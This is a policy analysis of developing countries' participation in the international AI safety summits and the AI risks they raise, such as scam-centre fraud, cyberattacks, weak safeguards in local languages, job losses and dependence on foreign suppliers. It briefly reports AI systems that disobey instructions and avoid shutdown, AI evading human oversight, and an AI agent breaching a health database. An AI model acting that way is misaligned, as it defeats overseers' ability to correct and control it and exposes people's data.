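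If capacity decided attendance, governments with more experience of AI policy should attend more often. AI Safety Asia's count of the AI policy documents each government had adopted since 2020 is a rough measure of this experience. Chua and colleagues cite the count but warn that it includes documents unrelated to safety.

| Country | AI policy documents | Summits attended, of three |
|---|---|---|
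| Singapore | At least 45 | 3 |
| Philippines | 23 | 2 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 2 |
| Thailand | 17 | 1 |
| Vietnam | 16 | 1 |
| Malaysia | 12 | 0 |

The order of the six countries is suspiciously perfect. The top three are also the three that the hosts invited from the start. The British government may have picked them because they were active in AI policy, or the invitations may have led them to write more of it, but six countries are too few to tell which.

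The cases outside the table fit this explanation less well. Cambodia went to Paris with neither a national AI strategy nor any AI regulation. Malaysia had published an AI roadmap in 2021, belonged to the main international committee on AI standards and had contributed to discussions at UNESCO, so its officials were evidently able to work abroad. The Philippines skipped the Paris summit in February 2025 but took part in ministerial talks that UNESCO held alongside it. It therefore had a representative in Paris, whether sent for the talks or already posted there, so a lack of representatives does not explain why it missed the summit.

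Capacity depends on staff as well as money. Brunei has a high income but fewer than half a million people, and a single telecoms regulator leads its work on AI. That regulator assembled 25 experts in May 2024 and released a draft guide to AI ethics by July. Brunei's panelists told AI Safety Asia that a country of its size can copy good rules quickly, but such a country can still have nobody to spare for a summit.

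Even among countries invited to Seoul, developing countries that signed the ministers' statement were twice as likely as rich ones to be missing from the UK Government's list of participants (four of nine, against four of eighteen). Stretched ministries could explain this, although the rates would have been equal if two more developing countries had been listed. Seoul also attracted limited interest more generally. The Asia Business Daily expected it to get less attention because a full meeting in Paris was already planned, and Mozilla's head of public policy had said that she would skip Seoul to concentrate on Paris. A ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi that could afford only one trip might reasonably have chosen Paris too.

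### What the roundtables can show about willingness

Chua and colleagues also conclude that a country absent from a summit was not necessarily unwilling to take part. Their evidence comes from six roundtables that AI Safety Asia ran between September 2024 and March 2025. Several government officials there said it was important for their country to be represented at international meetings on AI. Chua and colleagues count "over 30" panelists in one place and 29 in another, and say that more than 1,000 people took part in all. The panelists came from government, universities, companies and civil society, and included at least one expert on AI governance for each of the region's eleven countries, a local person where possible. The researchers wrote a profile of each country from the discussion, filled the gaps from published documents and sent the draft to the panelists for correction.

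The method is good for learning how local experts see their own country, but weaker for learning why a government missed a particular summit. The roundtables discussed how to balance extinction risks against more ordinary ones, and the profiles don't include a minister's account of an invitation that the government declined or never received. Officials on a public panel, hosted by an organisation that exists to promote AI safety in Asia, were unlikely to say that their government did not care. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own session, while the other eight countries shared three, so the countries that had missed the most summits got the least time to explain why. Chua and colleagues admit that the attention was uneven and that the presence of officials may have tilted the talk towards government policy. They are suitably careful about absence, which they say "may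 not necessarily indicate unwillingness".

These governments' actions elsewhere are better evidence of their interest in AI governance than their panelists' statements. Vietnam was active in meetings of ASEAN's digital ministers during the period when it missed the first two summits. Cambodia sat on ASEAN's working group on AI. Malaysia, absent from all three summits, proposed a regional AI safety network as ASEAN chair in 2025. Even officials from Myanmar, whose military government is diplomatically isolated, attended ASEAN workshops on new technology. As ASEAN members, all of them could attend its meetings without a host's invitation, and the trips were shorter. This record suggests that Malaysia and Vietnam, at least, were not indifferent to AI governance. The record for Brunei and Laos is too sparse to judge.

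### Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria

Poverty alone does not explain which countries were missing from Seoul. Rwanda, the poorest of the three African signatories, has the clearest record of attending, since the official lists of participants include it but omit Kenya and Nigeria. Malaysia and Thailand, both upper-middle-income countries, did not sign.

The three African countries that signed at Seoul were there partly because their invitations carried over from Bletchley, a chance that more than fifty other African countries did not get. Poverty did not stop these three from signing, but their example doesn't show how many of the others would have come if invited.

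Rwanda had also made AI diplomacy a speciality. According to Okolo and Raji, it leads the Commonwealth Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which was founded in April 2023, half a year before Bletchley. Rwanda and Singapore wrote an AI handbook for small states together. In January 2024 Rwanda's technology minister announced that the country would host a continental summit on AI, which drew more than 2,000 delegates from almost a hundred countries in April 2025. A government with few resources can do this if it puts a large share of them into one subject, but most will reasonably choose a subject other than AI.

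Poverty may still have indirectly affected which countries the hosts invited. A host that wants two or three African guests will tend to pick governments that already have something to say about AI. By Okolo and Raji's count, thirteen African countries, including Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria, had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. A country that cannot afford to write a strategy is less likely to come to a host's attention. A government's visibility in AI policy therefore seems to have mattered more for the summits than how poor its country was, but poor countries are less often visible.

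The three signatures are also limited evidence, because poverty might keep a government from helping to draft a text without keeping it from signing. The published record does not show whether Rwanda's delegation changed any of the wording.

### Avoiding one side or the other

The last explanation is that many Southeast Asian governments try to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, and so might avoid a meeting that looked like one side's project. *Missing SEA(t)*, an article in the student magazine *Glimpse from the Globe*, makes this argument most plainly, claiming that the region's non-alignment "means choosing not to fully engage in these summits". It cites no official, document or interview to support this, and it wrongly describes Singapore as the only Southeast Asian delegation at Seoul, when the Philippines also attended.

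More expert writers discuss great-power rivalry but do not use it to explain missed summits. Ee and Kraprayoon mention the region's "delicate balancing act" between the two powers in a passage about Chinese cyber espionage, but do not connect it with attendance. Chua and colleagues advise ASEAN governments to handle the rivalry pragmatically, but attribute missed summits to limited capacity and development priorities.

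A wish to avoid taking sides between the United States and China does not seem to explain why most Southeast Asian governments were absent from Bletchley and Seoul. It should have led the governments most attached to neutrality to decline invitations from Western hosts or refuse to sign. Yet Indonesia, which has championed non-alignment since the 1950s, signed the joint texts at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and Singapore, which also tries to avoid choosing between the two powers, attended all three summits. Seven of ASEAN's ten members at the time were probably not invited to Bletchley or Seoul, so their absence was probably not a refusal. China had itself signed at Bletchley and sent officials to Seoul's second day, so a Southeast Asian minister's attendance would hardly have offended Beijing.

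Vietnam, the best case for the theory, attended the Paris summit but did not sign the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it either, so signing would have been an unlikely way to join the American camp. Vietnam's government may have had its own reason to be cautious about the text. Laos, which has an agreement with a Chinese college to cooperate on AI research, stayed away from all three summits, as the theory would predict. It also has no AI law and very few specialists, which would be enough to explain its absence.

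Rivalry between the major powers probably did shape the Seoul summit, through the hosts' handling of China. South Korea wanted China involved but not seated among the leaders, so it settled on inviting China to the second day. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada calls this cautious engagement. Geopolitics therefore helped to keep China out of the leaders' session, though not out of the next day's talks on severe risks. This did not depend on any Southeast Asian government being nervous.

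### Ranking the explanations

The guest list is the best-supported explanation. It fully accounts for richer countries' dominance of the leaders' session and for most of Southeast Asia's absences from the first two summits. Attendance also jumped at Paris, as one would expect if invitations had been the obstacle.

The frontier agenda is the next most important reason. It helps explain why rich countries led the discussion among those present, but not why other countries were absent. Safety institutes are a slightly less important reason. They gave a few governments something to report at Seoul and most of the technical work afterwards, but they were partly a product of the same agenda.

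Limited capacity ranks fourth, though it could well belong higher. It is the most natural explanation for Indonesia's and the Philippines' uneven attendance. It may have done the most harm in the weeks before the summit, when officials had to read and respond to drafts, and a list of participants would not show that harm. Non-alignment ranks last because there is little direct evidence for it and several cases count against it.

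Unpublished documents could change this order. The hosts' correspondence from early 2024 would show whether they informally asked India or Indonesia about joining the leaders' session and were politely refused. If so, the published guest list would reflect other governments' choices as well as the hosts'. The replies to the invitations would show whether Indonesia and Kenya cited cost, a clash of dates or politics. France's invitation list for the Paris summit would show whether Malaysia chose not to attend or was not invited.

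The drafts of the ministers' statement would be even more useful. If Kenya received the text and sent no comments, it probably had too few staff. But if Kenya sent a paragraph on mobile-money fraud and the larger delegations removed it, a staff shortage would not explain its absence from the final statement.

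## Which AI risks do developing countries raise?

Governments and researchers in developing countries mostly raise societal risks, such as fraud, job losses and models that work badly in local languages. They also worry about cyberattacks and dependence on foreign companies. They mention severe risks less often, though in October 2026 Malaysia's digital minister told parliament about AI systems that disobey instructions and avoid shutdown.

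Little is on record from the summits, so most of the evidence comes from regional declarations, national strategies, news reports and research. It matters who raised each concern, because a researcher in Cape Town does not speak for the South African government.

### Fraud from the scam centres

Criminal groups in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos run scam centres, where large numbers of workers defraud strangers over the internet. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a UN estimate that hundreds of thousands of people work in Southeast Asia's scam centres, many of them victims of trafficking. A retired teacher in Ohio might lose her savings to a man who answered an advertisement for an office job and now cannot leave the centre. Americans alone lost an estimated $3.5 billion to these groups in 2023.

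AI could make scam centres more productive. A worker can keep up only a few conversations at once, and only in languages they know. With a language model, the same worker can manage many more, in more languages and better prose. A cloned voice or faked video may win over a victim who has become suspicious. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might eventually run the whole fraud. In February 2025, Ee and Kraprayoon cited an experiment in which agents completed a scam from start to finish 36 percent of the time. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so current ones would probably succeed more often.

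It is less clear how much AI has added to the losses, because the $3.5 billion includes fraud committed without AI.

Ee and Kraprayoon want safety testers to learn how these groups work. A tester in London might check whether a model can help a beginner write a convincing message, but a scam centre already employs people who can do that. It would gain more from a model that could keep two hundred conversations going without mixing up the victims, and the tester's check would miss that ability.

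Southeast Asian governments have repeatedly raised fraud, but largely as a matter of crime or labour. *ASEAN Signs Bangkok Digital Declaration to Fight Cyber Scams* (Ahmad, 2025) reports that ASEAN's members signed the declaration in January 2025, promising closer cooperation against online scams. *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits* (Silvestre, 2026) describes a declaration that ASEAN leaders adopted in November 2026 at the Philippines' prompting. It seeks stronger safeguards against fraudulent recruitment, including the online job offers that lure people into scam operations. A count of statements on AI safety could easily miss both declarations.

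None of the three countries where the fraud centres operate attended the Seoul summit. The United States did, so an American official could have raised the victims' losses.

### Cyberattacks on weakly defended states

Chua and colleagues list poor cybersecurity among the problems that Southeast Asian countries share. Better AI makes weak defences more dangerous. Breaking into a network has usually required skilled people, who are scarce and tend to go after valuable targets. If a model can do part of their work cheaply, a provincial hospital or a small ministry becomes worth attacking.

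Ee and Kraprayoon list terrorists and foreign states, above all China, as likely attackers alongside criminals. Terrorist groups linked to the Islamic State and al-Qaeda have long troubled Indonesia and the Philippines, and China often spies on the region's governments. In early 2025, Ee and Kraprayoon thought AI was still of limited use for cyberattacks.

By late 2026 governments were treating such attacks as a present problem. CNN Indonesia reported in *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) that Nezar Patria, the Indonesian deputy minister who had planned to attend the Seoul summit, was working with the national cyber agency on rules against attacks by AI agents. Permadi (2026), however, argues in *Cybersecurity governance*, an opinion article for The Jakarta Post, that Indonesia already has plans for its defence but lacks the enforcement powers, money and urgency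 to carry them out.

Singapore's government has been more specific about what it wants from AI companies. In October 2026 K Shanmugam, its coordinating minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, among others. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health database earlier in the year. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports Shanmugam as saying that Singapore and many other countries wanted early warnings and wanted to know immediately what had happened in such incidents. Ng's *Singapore International Cyber Week* (2026) reports that governments made similar requests to Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed-door meeting. Neither report names the other countries, so it is unclear how many were developing ones.

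Shanmugam also compared the most advanced AI security tools to powerful weapons and argued for care over who gets them. The comparison is sensible, but restricting access could create a problem for poorer states. Defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws, and a government without them would have to wait for someone else to report the flaws in its systems. Access to AI is therefore partly a safety concern for Southeast Asian governments, and Ee and Kraprayoon want defensive tools that those governments can afford.

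### Models that understand some languages badly

Language models learn languages and safety rules largely from examples. When developers have few examples in a language, a model may misunderstand its speakers and have weaker safeguards. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that weak safeguards in one language affect everyone, because people anywhere can write to the model in that language.

At the New Delhi summit, Abhishek Singh, who heads the Indian government's AI programme, raised the concern that developers evaluate most models mainly on English tests, although India has 22 official languages. He was speaking at the launch of a research network on AI safety in the Global South, which Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes.

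Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave a medical example at the same event. English speakers say that a pregnant woman's "waters have broken", but the equivalent in some African languages literally means "thrown away water". A model that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency. Translating an English test would be a poor way to find this fault, because the translator might choose wording that the model handles well but patients don't use. The test needs questions from people who speak the language at home, preferably including some who have worked in a clinic.

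Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub, which develops language technology, warned that a farming assistant with a male voice might increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. This risk has little to do with translation, and testers could not detect it just by reading the assistant's answers. It would take fieldwork to find out whether it happens.

These tests are hard to scale. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane works on 50 of them. Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's work on responsible AI, said the difficulty was extending careful local testing to thousands of languages and continuing it as models change. One partial answer is to build a safeguard for a single language. Ee and Kraprayoon mention Typhoon2-Safety, which checks Thai text for unsafe content. Another partial answer is joint testing, such as the tests Singapore's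 safety institute ran with Japan.

### Jobs that foreign firms can take away

The Philippines worries about its outsourcing industry partly because foreign companies decide whether to automate the work. The Philippine government can tax or regulate a bank in Manila that replaces its own clerks with software, or make it pay compensation, but it has much less power over a foreign bank that ends its contract with a Manila call centre.

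Chua and colleagues do not measure how many jobs have been lost. African governments have also listed job displacement among AI's main risks. In India, Singh wanted AI companies to share data on how people use their models so that governments could plan retraining, according to *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Transformer doubted that retraining would be nearly enough if AI kept improving at the pace many people expect.

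AI also creates work that can harm the people who do it. In *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Anthony, Sharma and Noor describe contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day to train or moderate AI systems. Some of the material shows murder, rape or child abuse, and many of the workers get little or no counselling. Their work makes models safer for users elsewhere, which is one reason some researchers want AI safety to cover the whole supply chain.

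### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Dependence on foreign AI is the broadest of these concerns and the hardest to classify. It becomes a safety concern when a government cannot find out what has gone wrong or do anything about it, though buying AI from abroad is not dangerous in itself. For example, a health ministry might use a foreign model to sort patients by urgency, and an update might make the model worse at recognising malaria. The ministry may not know about the update and probably has no contractual right to the old version.

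Complaints can also go to the wrong office. Anthony and colleagues explain that large technology companies tend to keep their policy and safety teams at headquarters, usually in the United States, while regional offices handle sales and operations. A consumer group in Jakarta that reports a harmful system may reach a manager with no authority to change it. Governments also have reason to be cautious, since a strict rule might drive away investment they badly want.

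*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) treats dependence on both American and Chinese companies as a risk to African sovereignty. It cites Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres. That investment would also give African researchers and firms more local computing power, so it may reduce their dependence on data centres abroad while increasing their dependence on Huawei.

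Rich countries have a milder version of the same problem. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," Singapore's minister Shanmugam said in October 2026. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in New Delhi that the "global north" of AI was "two countries and a few companies". But Shanmugam could meet several of the leading companies at a conference in his own city, which few ministers from poorer countries could do.

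### The African Union's four classes of risk

The African Union endorsed its *Continental AI Strategy* in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. The strategy sorts the main risks into four classes.

| Class | Harms in it |
|---|---|
| Environmental risks | Carbon emissions, use of scarce fresh water to cool data centres, electronic waste |
| System-level risks | Bias and discrimination, loss of privacy, misuse of personal data |
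| Structural risks | Wider gender gaps, job displacement, unequal access to AI, use of creative work without permission |
| Risks to African values | Disinformation and hate speech, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence, misuse of indigenous knowledge |

The Seoul ministers named two severe risks, AI help with chemical or biological weapons and AI evasion of human oversight, and neither is in the African Union's classes. The ministers chose risks by their potential severity and planned to set thresholds for them, while the African Union grouped harms by what they damage and did not rank them. Governments can use the classes to check whether they have overlooked a harm, but not to decide whether to deal with water use or election fraud first.

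Some of the choices reflect African experience. Okolo and Raji link the environmental class to pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, which they blame largely on foreign companies. They also contrast the strategy with the EU's AI law, which classifies AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk.

African institutions had considered human control of AI before the Bletchley summit. The strategy recalls a resolution, adopted two years earlier in 2021, in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain human control over AI and sought to make that requirement a human rights principle. The commission was concerned with rights, and a machine that makes decisions about people without a human check is a more ordinary problem than a model that deceives its makers. But both problems call partly for the same remedy, a human who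 can step in.

### What Southeast Asian ministers said about loss of control

The clearest statement on loss of control came from Malaysia, which attended none of the first three summits. On 28 October 2026 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the government knew of the risks of autonomous AI, including systems that act against human instructions and avoid being turned off. He cited reports by Anthropic. He was explaining a planned AI governance law that would also cover impersonation and false information, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. The ministry was preparing safety tests and standards to support the law, and a "sovereign" AI cloud to protect strategic data.

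Gobind's evidence about loss of control came from Anthropic, which makes the systems, and he would have had less to tell parliament if the company had published less. For the same reason, Singapore's request for prompt reporting matters to countries that cannot test frontier models themselves.

Singapore's digital ministry had told parliament three weeks earlier, in answer to questions about frontier models, that more capable AI needed stronger safeguards and that humans should "remain in control and accountable where it matters". Indonesian ministers have been less explicit. Meutya Hafid, the digital minister, described a meeting with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, and stressed the need for regulation to reduce AI's risks, as reported in CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bertemu 'Bapak AI' Dunia, Ini yang Dibahas* (2026). Her deputy called for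 strict precautions in finance and healthcare, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026).

These three governments are a small part of the region, and Singapore is not a developing country by the World Bank's measure. But Malaysia's statement shows that a government can take loss of control seriously without having attended the early summits, and can address it in the same bill as impersonation.

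### Is catastrophe a low priority for countries without access?

Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Transformer reported that catastrophic risks were not high on the agenda for most developing countries, which were more worried about access to AI. Singh, one of the summit's organisers, said that the risks were still there but that "the worst has not come true". Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, argued for haste in 2026, saying, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

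The argument for this order of priorities is strong. A ministry with three officials who understand AI can do little about a model developed in California, but it can get computers into schools or warn pensioners about scams that use cloned voices, and people would notice the results within a year.

The best evidence of what governments emphasise comes from Africa. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten countries and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, as well as the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated how much attention each country gave to development and to safety, which included ethics and governance. All thirteen national strategies scored high on development, while the safety ratings varied much more.

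| Attention to safety | In the national strategy | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Nine countries are in both columns. In four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), the strategy scored higher on safety than the speeches. The reverse was true only for South Africa. Leaders may talk more about opportunity because they are addressing investors and voters, or the strategies may contain promises that nobody expects to keep. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the three African signatories at Seoul, all have strategies in the top two groups.

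The ratings are judgements by two researchers, and the sample excludes some documents because of their language. The countries it covers are also further ahead than most of Africa. These limits make the exact ratings uncertain, but the emphasis on development is too consistent to be explained by scoring errors.

Iluobe and Selvan accept this description but reject the idea that safety is a luxury for later. They argue that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already reached African countries, and that technology companies help decide what governments treat as urgent. Their argument is stronger for societal risks than for catastrophic ones, which have not happened yet and which a small ministry can do little to prevent. The low-priority view therefore fairly describes what many African governments say, and it is a defensible basis for allocating scarce staff. But it is wrong to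 treat access and safety as alternatives, since a country may need AI to defend its networks and may be harmed by AI that does not understand its languages.

### Did the summits define safety too narrowly?

Anthony and colleagues argue that the main risks facing the Global South have less to do with system failures than with "long-standing patterns of extraction, exclusion, or marginalization". In New Delhi, Thigo similarly argued that safety should include environmental harm, bias and misinformation over a system's whole life. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream AI safety discussions had not adequately included the Global South's expertise and realities.

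The risks that developing countries raise mostly differ from those in the Seoul ministers' final text. The text left out fraud and job losses, and the two severe risks it named have almost nothing in common with the four classes of risk that governments across Africa endorsed.

Public opinion is weaker evidence. Anthony and colleagues cite the 2021 World Risk Poll, in which distrust of AI was highest among people in lower-income countries. The poll came before ChatGPT, so few respondents could have used a modern chatbot. People might also distrust AI because of job losses, police cameras or films about robots, and the level of distrust does not show which.

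Governments are often the source of the harm from police cameras. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear the authorities will use facial recognition against opponents. Ugandan police said their cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. A Ugandan minister is unlikely to describe the use of facial recognition against opponents as a danger at a summit, even though the African Union's strategy lists unlawful surveillance. Asking more governments what worries them would therefore not reveal everything that worries their citizens.

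A wide definition of safety also has drawbacks. The African Union's list runs from electronic waste to intellectual property, and people who understand one usually know little about the other. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that promotes international dialogue, told Transformer he worried that the seven themes of the New Delhi summit would dilute what Bletchley had started. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained at the network's launch that safety had no clear definition and that companies faced no penalty for being unsafe. If "safety" covers every harm, a company can claim to be working on it while avoiding the difficult parts.

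The complaint about narrowness is still well founded for the Seoul summit. The hosts could have kept a separate session on frontier models and added a paragraph naming fraud and job losses to the safety section of the text, without requiring anyone to stop working on the risk of biological weapons.

### Do developing countries share the severe risks?

Segun and colleagues describe the risks of frontier models as universal, though unequal in their effects, and want African governments involved in managing them. Only 26.8 percent of the African states in the data they cite showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Chua and colleagues likewise recommend that ASEAN governments work together on catastrophic risks. Iluobe and Selvan go furthest, urging African governments to engage with global AI safety forums before others settle the rules.

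Countries that do not build AI models share the risks. A disease that someone made with a model's help would spread beyond the countries that build models, and it would probably kill more people where hospitals are few. Cyberattacks would probably also do more harm where defences are poor.

Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion among governments in these regions of what they call structural safety, which covers the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democracy, and advanced systems with goals that conflict with people's welfare. Morocco went further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI. Structural safety overlaps with the Seoul ministers' severe risks mainly on loss of control. The finding is somewhat overstated. Kenya's strategy names the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", the taking of a country's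 data for foreign profit. Both seem to fit Iluobe and Selvan's definition of a structural risk, as does the African Union's warning about foreign influence.

Some advocates who want developing countries to say more about AI catastrophe, including AI Safety Asia, are close to the AI safety movement. Iluobe and Selvan thank people they met at an effective altruism conference, and effective altruists have long treated preventing AI catastrophe as a top priority. These advocates' views are therefore weak evidence of what officials or the public in these regions think, though their arguments may still be right.

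Malaysia's bill is better evidence, because a government with its own voters and budget chose to include loss of control in it. The requests for faster reporting of AI-run cyberattacks are also evidence, because such attacks need a capable model and are therefore a frontier risk. Their victims may include patients whose records a hospital could not protect. Cyberattacks are the risk on which Southeast Asian governments come closest to sharing the concerns of the countries that led the discussion at Seoul. There is much less evidence that developing countries' governments are raising biological weapons, the other main danger the Seoul ministers had in mind.

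## Is AI safety worse served when developing countries are absent?

AI safety is probably worse served when developing countries are absent, though how much worse depends on the rule and the country. Advocates of inclusion tend to mix four arguments. The fairness argument is that people who live with AI's effects deserve a say in how governments handle them. The knowledge argument is that people in developing countries know about threats that outsiders miss. The compliance argument is that some safety rules fail if a single country ignores them. The influence argument is that a few developing countries can affect how companies build AI.

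The arguments need to be tested separately because they support inviting different people. A linguist from Laos could provide knowledge without a minister attending, but would be little help in securing compliance. The evidence is mostly indirect, since it is hard to trace an AI accident to a government's absence from a meeting.

### Fairness

Just before the Bletchley summit, the British research organisation GovAI published Adan's post *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which argues that it is wrong to exclude most countries from decisions that will affect them deeply. If a company in one country releases a system that produces convincing misinformation, people can use it to mislead voters anywhere.

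Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels Effect", in which EU regulations spread to countries that had no part in writing them, though the rules may not suit those countries' circumstances. Iluobe and Selvan warn of "governance dependency" in Africa, where countries that already use foreign AI could come to rely on foreign rules for it too. By their figures, Africa produces less than 0.5 percent of the world's machine learning and language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of institutes.

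The moral case is sound, and it applies to Laos as much as to India. It doesn't by itself show that absence makes AI less safe, because ten well-informed governments might write a better rule on biological weapons than 190 governments that negotiated fairly. The link to safety is stronger when governments are choosing which harms to work on first, because those present will start with the harms that worry them. But attending doesn't guarantee that a country's concerns will be included. The ministers' statement at Seoul left out fraud and job losses even though nine developing countries signed it.

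### Knowledge of local threats

Adan also argues that many countries in the Global South have faced AI problems that are less common in rich ones, and that some have gained unusual expertise by supplying and labelling data. Examples of these problems include Southeast Asia's scam centres and weak AI safeguards in some of the region's languages.

It is less clear that a minister has to bring this knowledge to a summit. Police investigators, nurses and linguists have more of it than most cabinet members. CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, an international coalition of companies and rights groups, asked the UN's new dialogue on AI governance to consider the experiences of data-labelling workers (CCG and GNI, 2026). A ministry seeking investment from the companies that buy this labour may represent these workers poorly.

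Governments have some information that nobody else can provide, such as police files on criminal groups and confidential reports of cyberattacks. Officials usually share these only with governments they trust, and regular meetings help build trust. Even so, two cyber agencies with a secure line would probably share more than two ministers would at an annual summit.

### Rules that must hold everywhere

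In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) suggests that compliance may be the strongest argument for including developing countries. The essay compares AI with climate change and pandemics, which no group of countries can handle alone, and with terrorism and cybercrime, whose perpetrators can move to wherever the rules are weakest.

Adan's example is the biological design tool, AI software that proposes new proteins or other biological molecules. These tools need much less computing power than frontier models, so people in many countries could build one. If one government fails to stop a laboratory from publishing a tool useful for making weapons, anyone can download it, and restrictions in every other country lose most of their value.

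Other rules need to apply in far fewer countries. A requirement to test frontier models before release needs to apply only where companies develop them, and a limit on large training runs needs to apply only where there are enough chips for such runs.

It is also uncertain whether including countries in negotiations makes them more likely to comply. Adan argues that governments that take part early are more likely to stay committed, and blames mistrust among excluded countries for the failure of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. These are weak examples because opposition inside rich countries contributed heavily to both failures. Talks on the investment treaty collapsed in 1998 after France, one of the participants, withdrew, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting treaty in 2012. Adan also mentions a counterexample, a global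 minimum tax on companies that began in the OECD and the G20 and later won the support of more than 130 countries.

Malaysia is a recent test case. In November 2026 the United States moved to tighten its restrictions on advanced AI chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, to close a loophole that Chinese firms had used (CNA, *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, 2026). Malaysia had been absent from the first three summits, but its government told data centres in the country to obey the American rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). It was already working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling. The dispute was expensive for Malaysia, with bankers saying that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

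The chip rules are meant to limit China's access to computing power, not to make models safer, but they show that a rule can work in a country that had no part in writing it. They work in Malaysia presumably because its data centres need American chips. The United States has no similar leverage over a biological design tool on a university's website, because it supplies nothing it could withhold. The effect of rules on such tools depends heavily on whether the local government wants to enforce them.

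Pressure can also push a country towards another supplier. Two months before the new curbs, Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project despite an American warning (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that export controls make countries less willing to cooperate on AI safety. Their publisher is based in China, the main target of those controls, but the Malaysian case gives their argument some support.

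### Influence over how AI is built

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) makes the fullest case that developing countries could influence AI safety. It focuses on future AI that can outperform the best humans at demanding tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand its own strategic position. Such a system could do serious damage around the world if it pursued goals that conflicted with human values. Research on preventing this had concentrated on the United States, China and Europe. Abungu and colleagues argue that some countries in the Global South could matter too, as places to train models, sources of human feedback, places where people adapt open models, and makers of international rules.

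The paper's main examples are India and Singapore. Both already took part in the early summits, and Singapore is rich. The paper therefore supports keeping those two countries in the summits more than it supports adding others, unless other countries have since become important in the same ways.

### Places to train models

Training a frontier model takes very many specialised chips, either in a supercomputer that the developer owns or in a data centre that rents out capacity. India had built 18 supercomputers by 2023, four of them on a list of the world's 500 fastest. Abungu and colleagues cite an estimate that only 325 to 1,400 of the world's tens of thousands of data centres were large enough to host an AI supercomputer, which then required at least 10 megawatts of power. They expected more large sites in countries with cheap land and governments eager for investment.

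American companies seemed to prefer to train near home; OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 in Iowa. Abungu and colleagues reply that distance matters much less for training a model than for answering users, who want fast responses. They also think data-protection laws might force companies to do some training abroad. They want host governments to require data centres to report large training runs and check who their customers are, and to enforce these rules with inspections and heavy fines. They concede that American regulation would remain the main control on American companies.

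They were right about the data centres. In the Malaysian state of Johor, planned projects would raise data centre capacity about eightfold to 7,000 megawatts, according to an estimate in AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) cites a forecast that Johor's new data centres could need 18 percent of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity supply by 2031, up from 6 percent in 2026.

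Much of this capacity will never train a frontier model, because data centres also store files and run finished models. But Malaysia's sites matter to developers in both leading AI countries. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026), a New York Times article in Portuguese translation, reports that American and Chinese companies are investing billions of dollars there. Chinese developers use data centres abroad to get high-end computing power without importing the chips, as The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) explains.

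Malaysian officials have also shown that they can set conditions for data centres. Johor has banned two kinds that use extreme amounts of water, and it requires new projects to show where their electricity will come from. The state of Selangor wants 30 percent local content in areas such as cooling systems. These conditions protect water, power and local business. A rule requiring reports of large training runs would be easy to write, but the government would need staff who could tell whether the reports were true.

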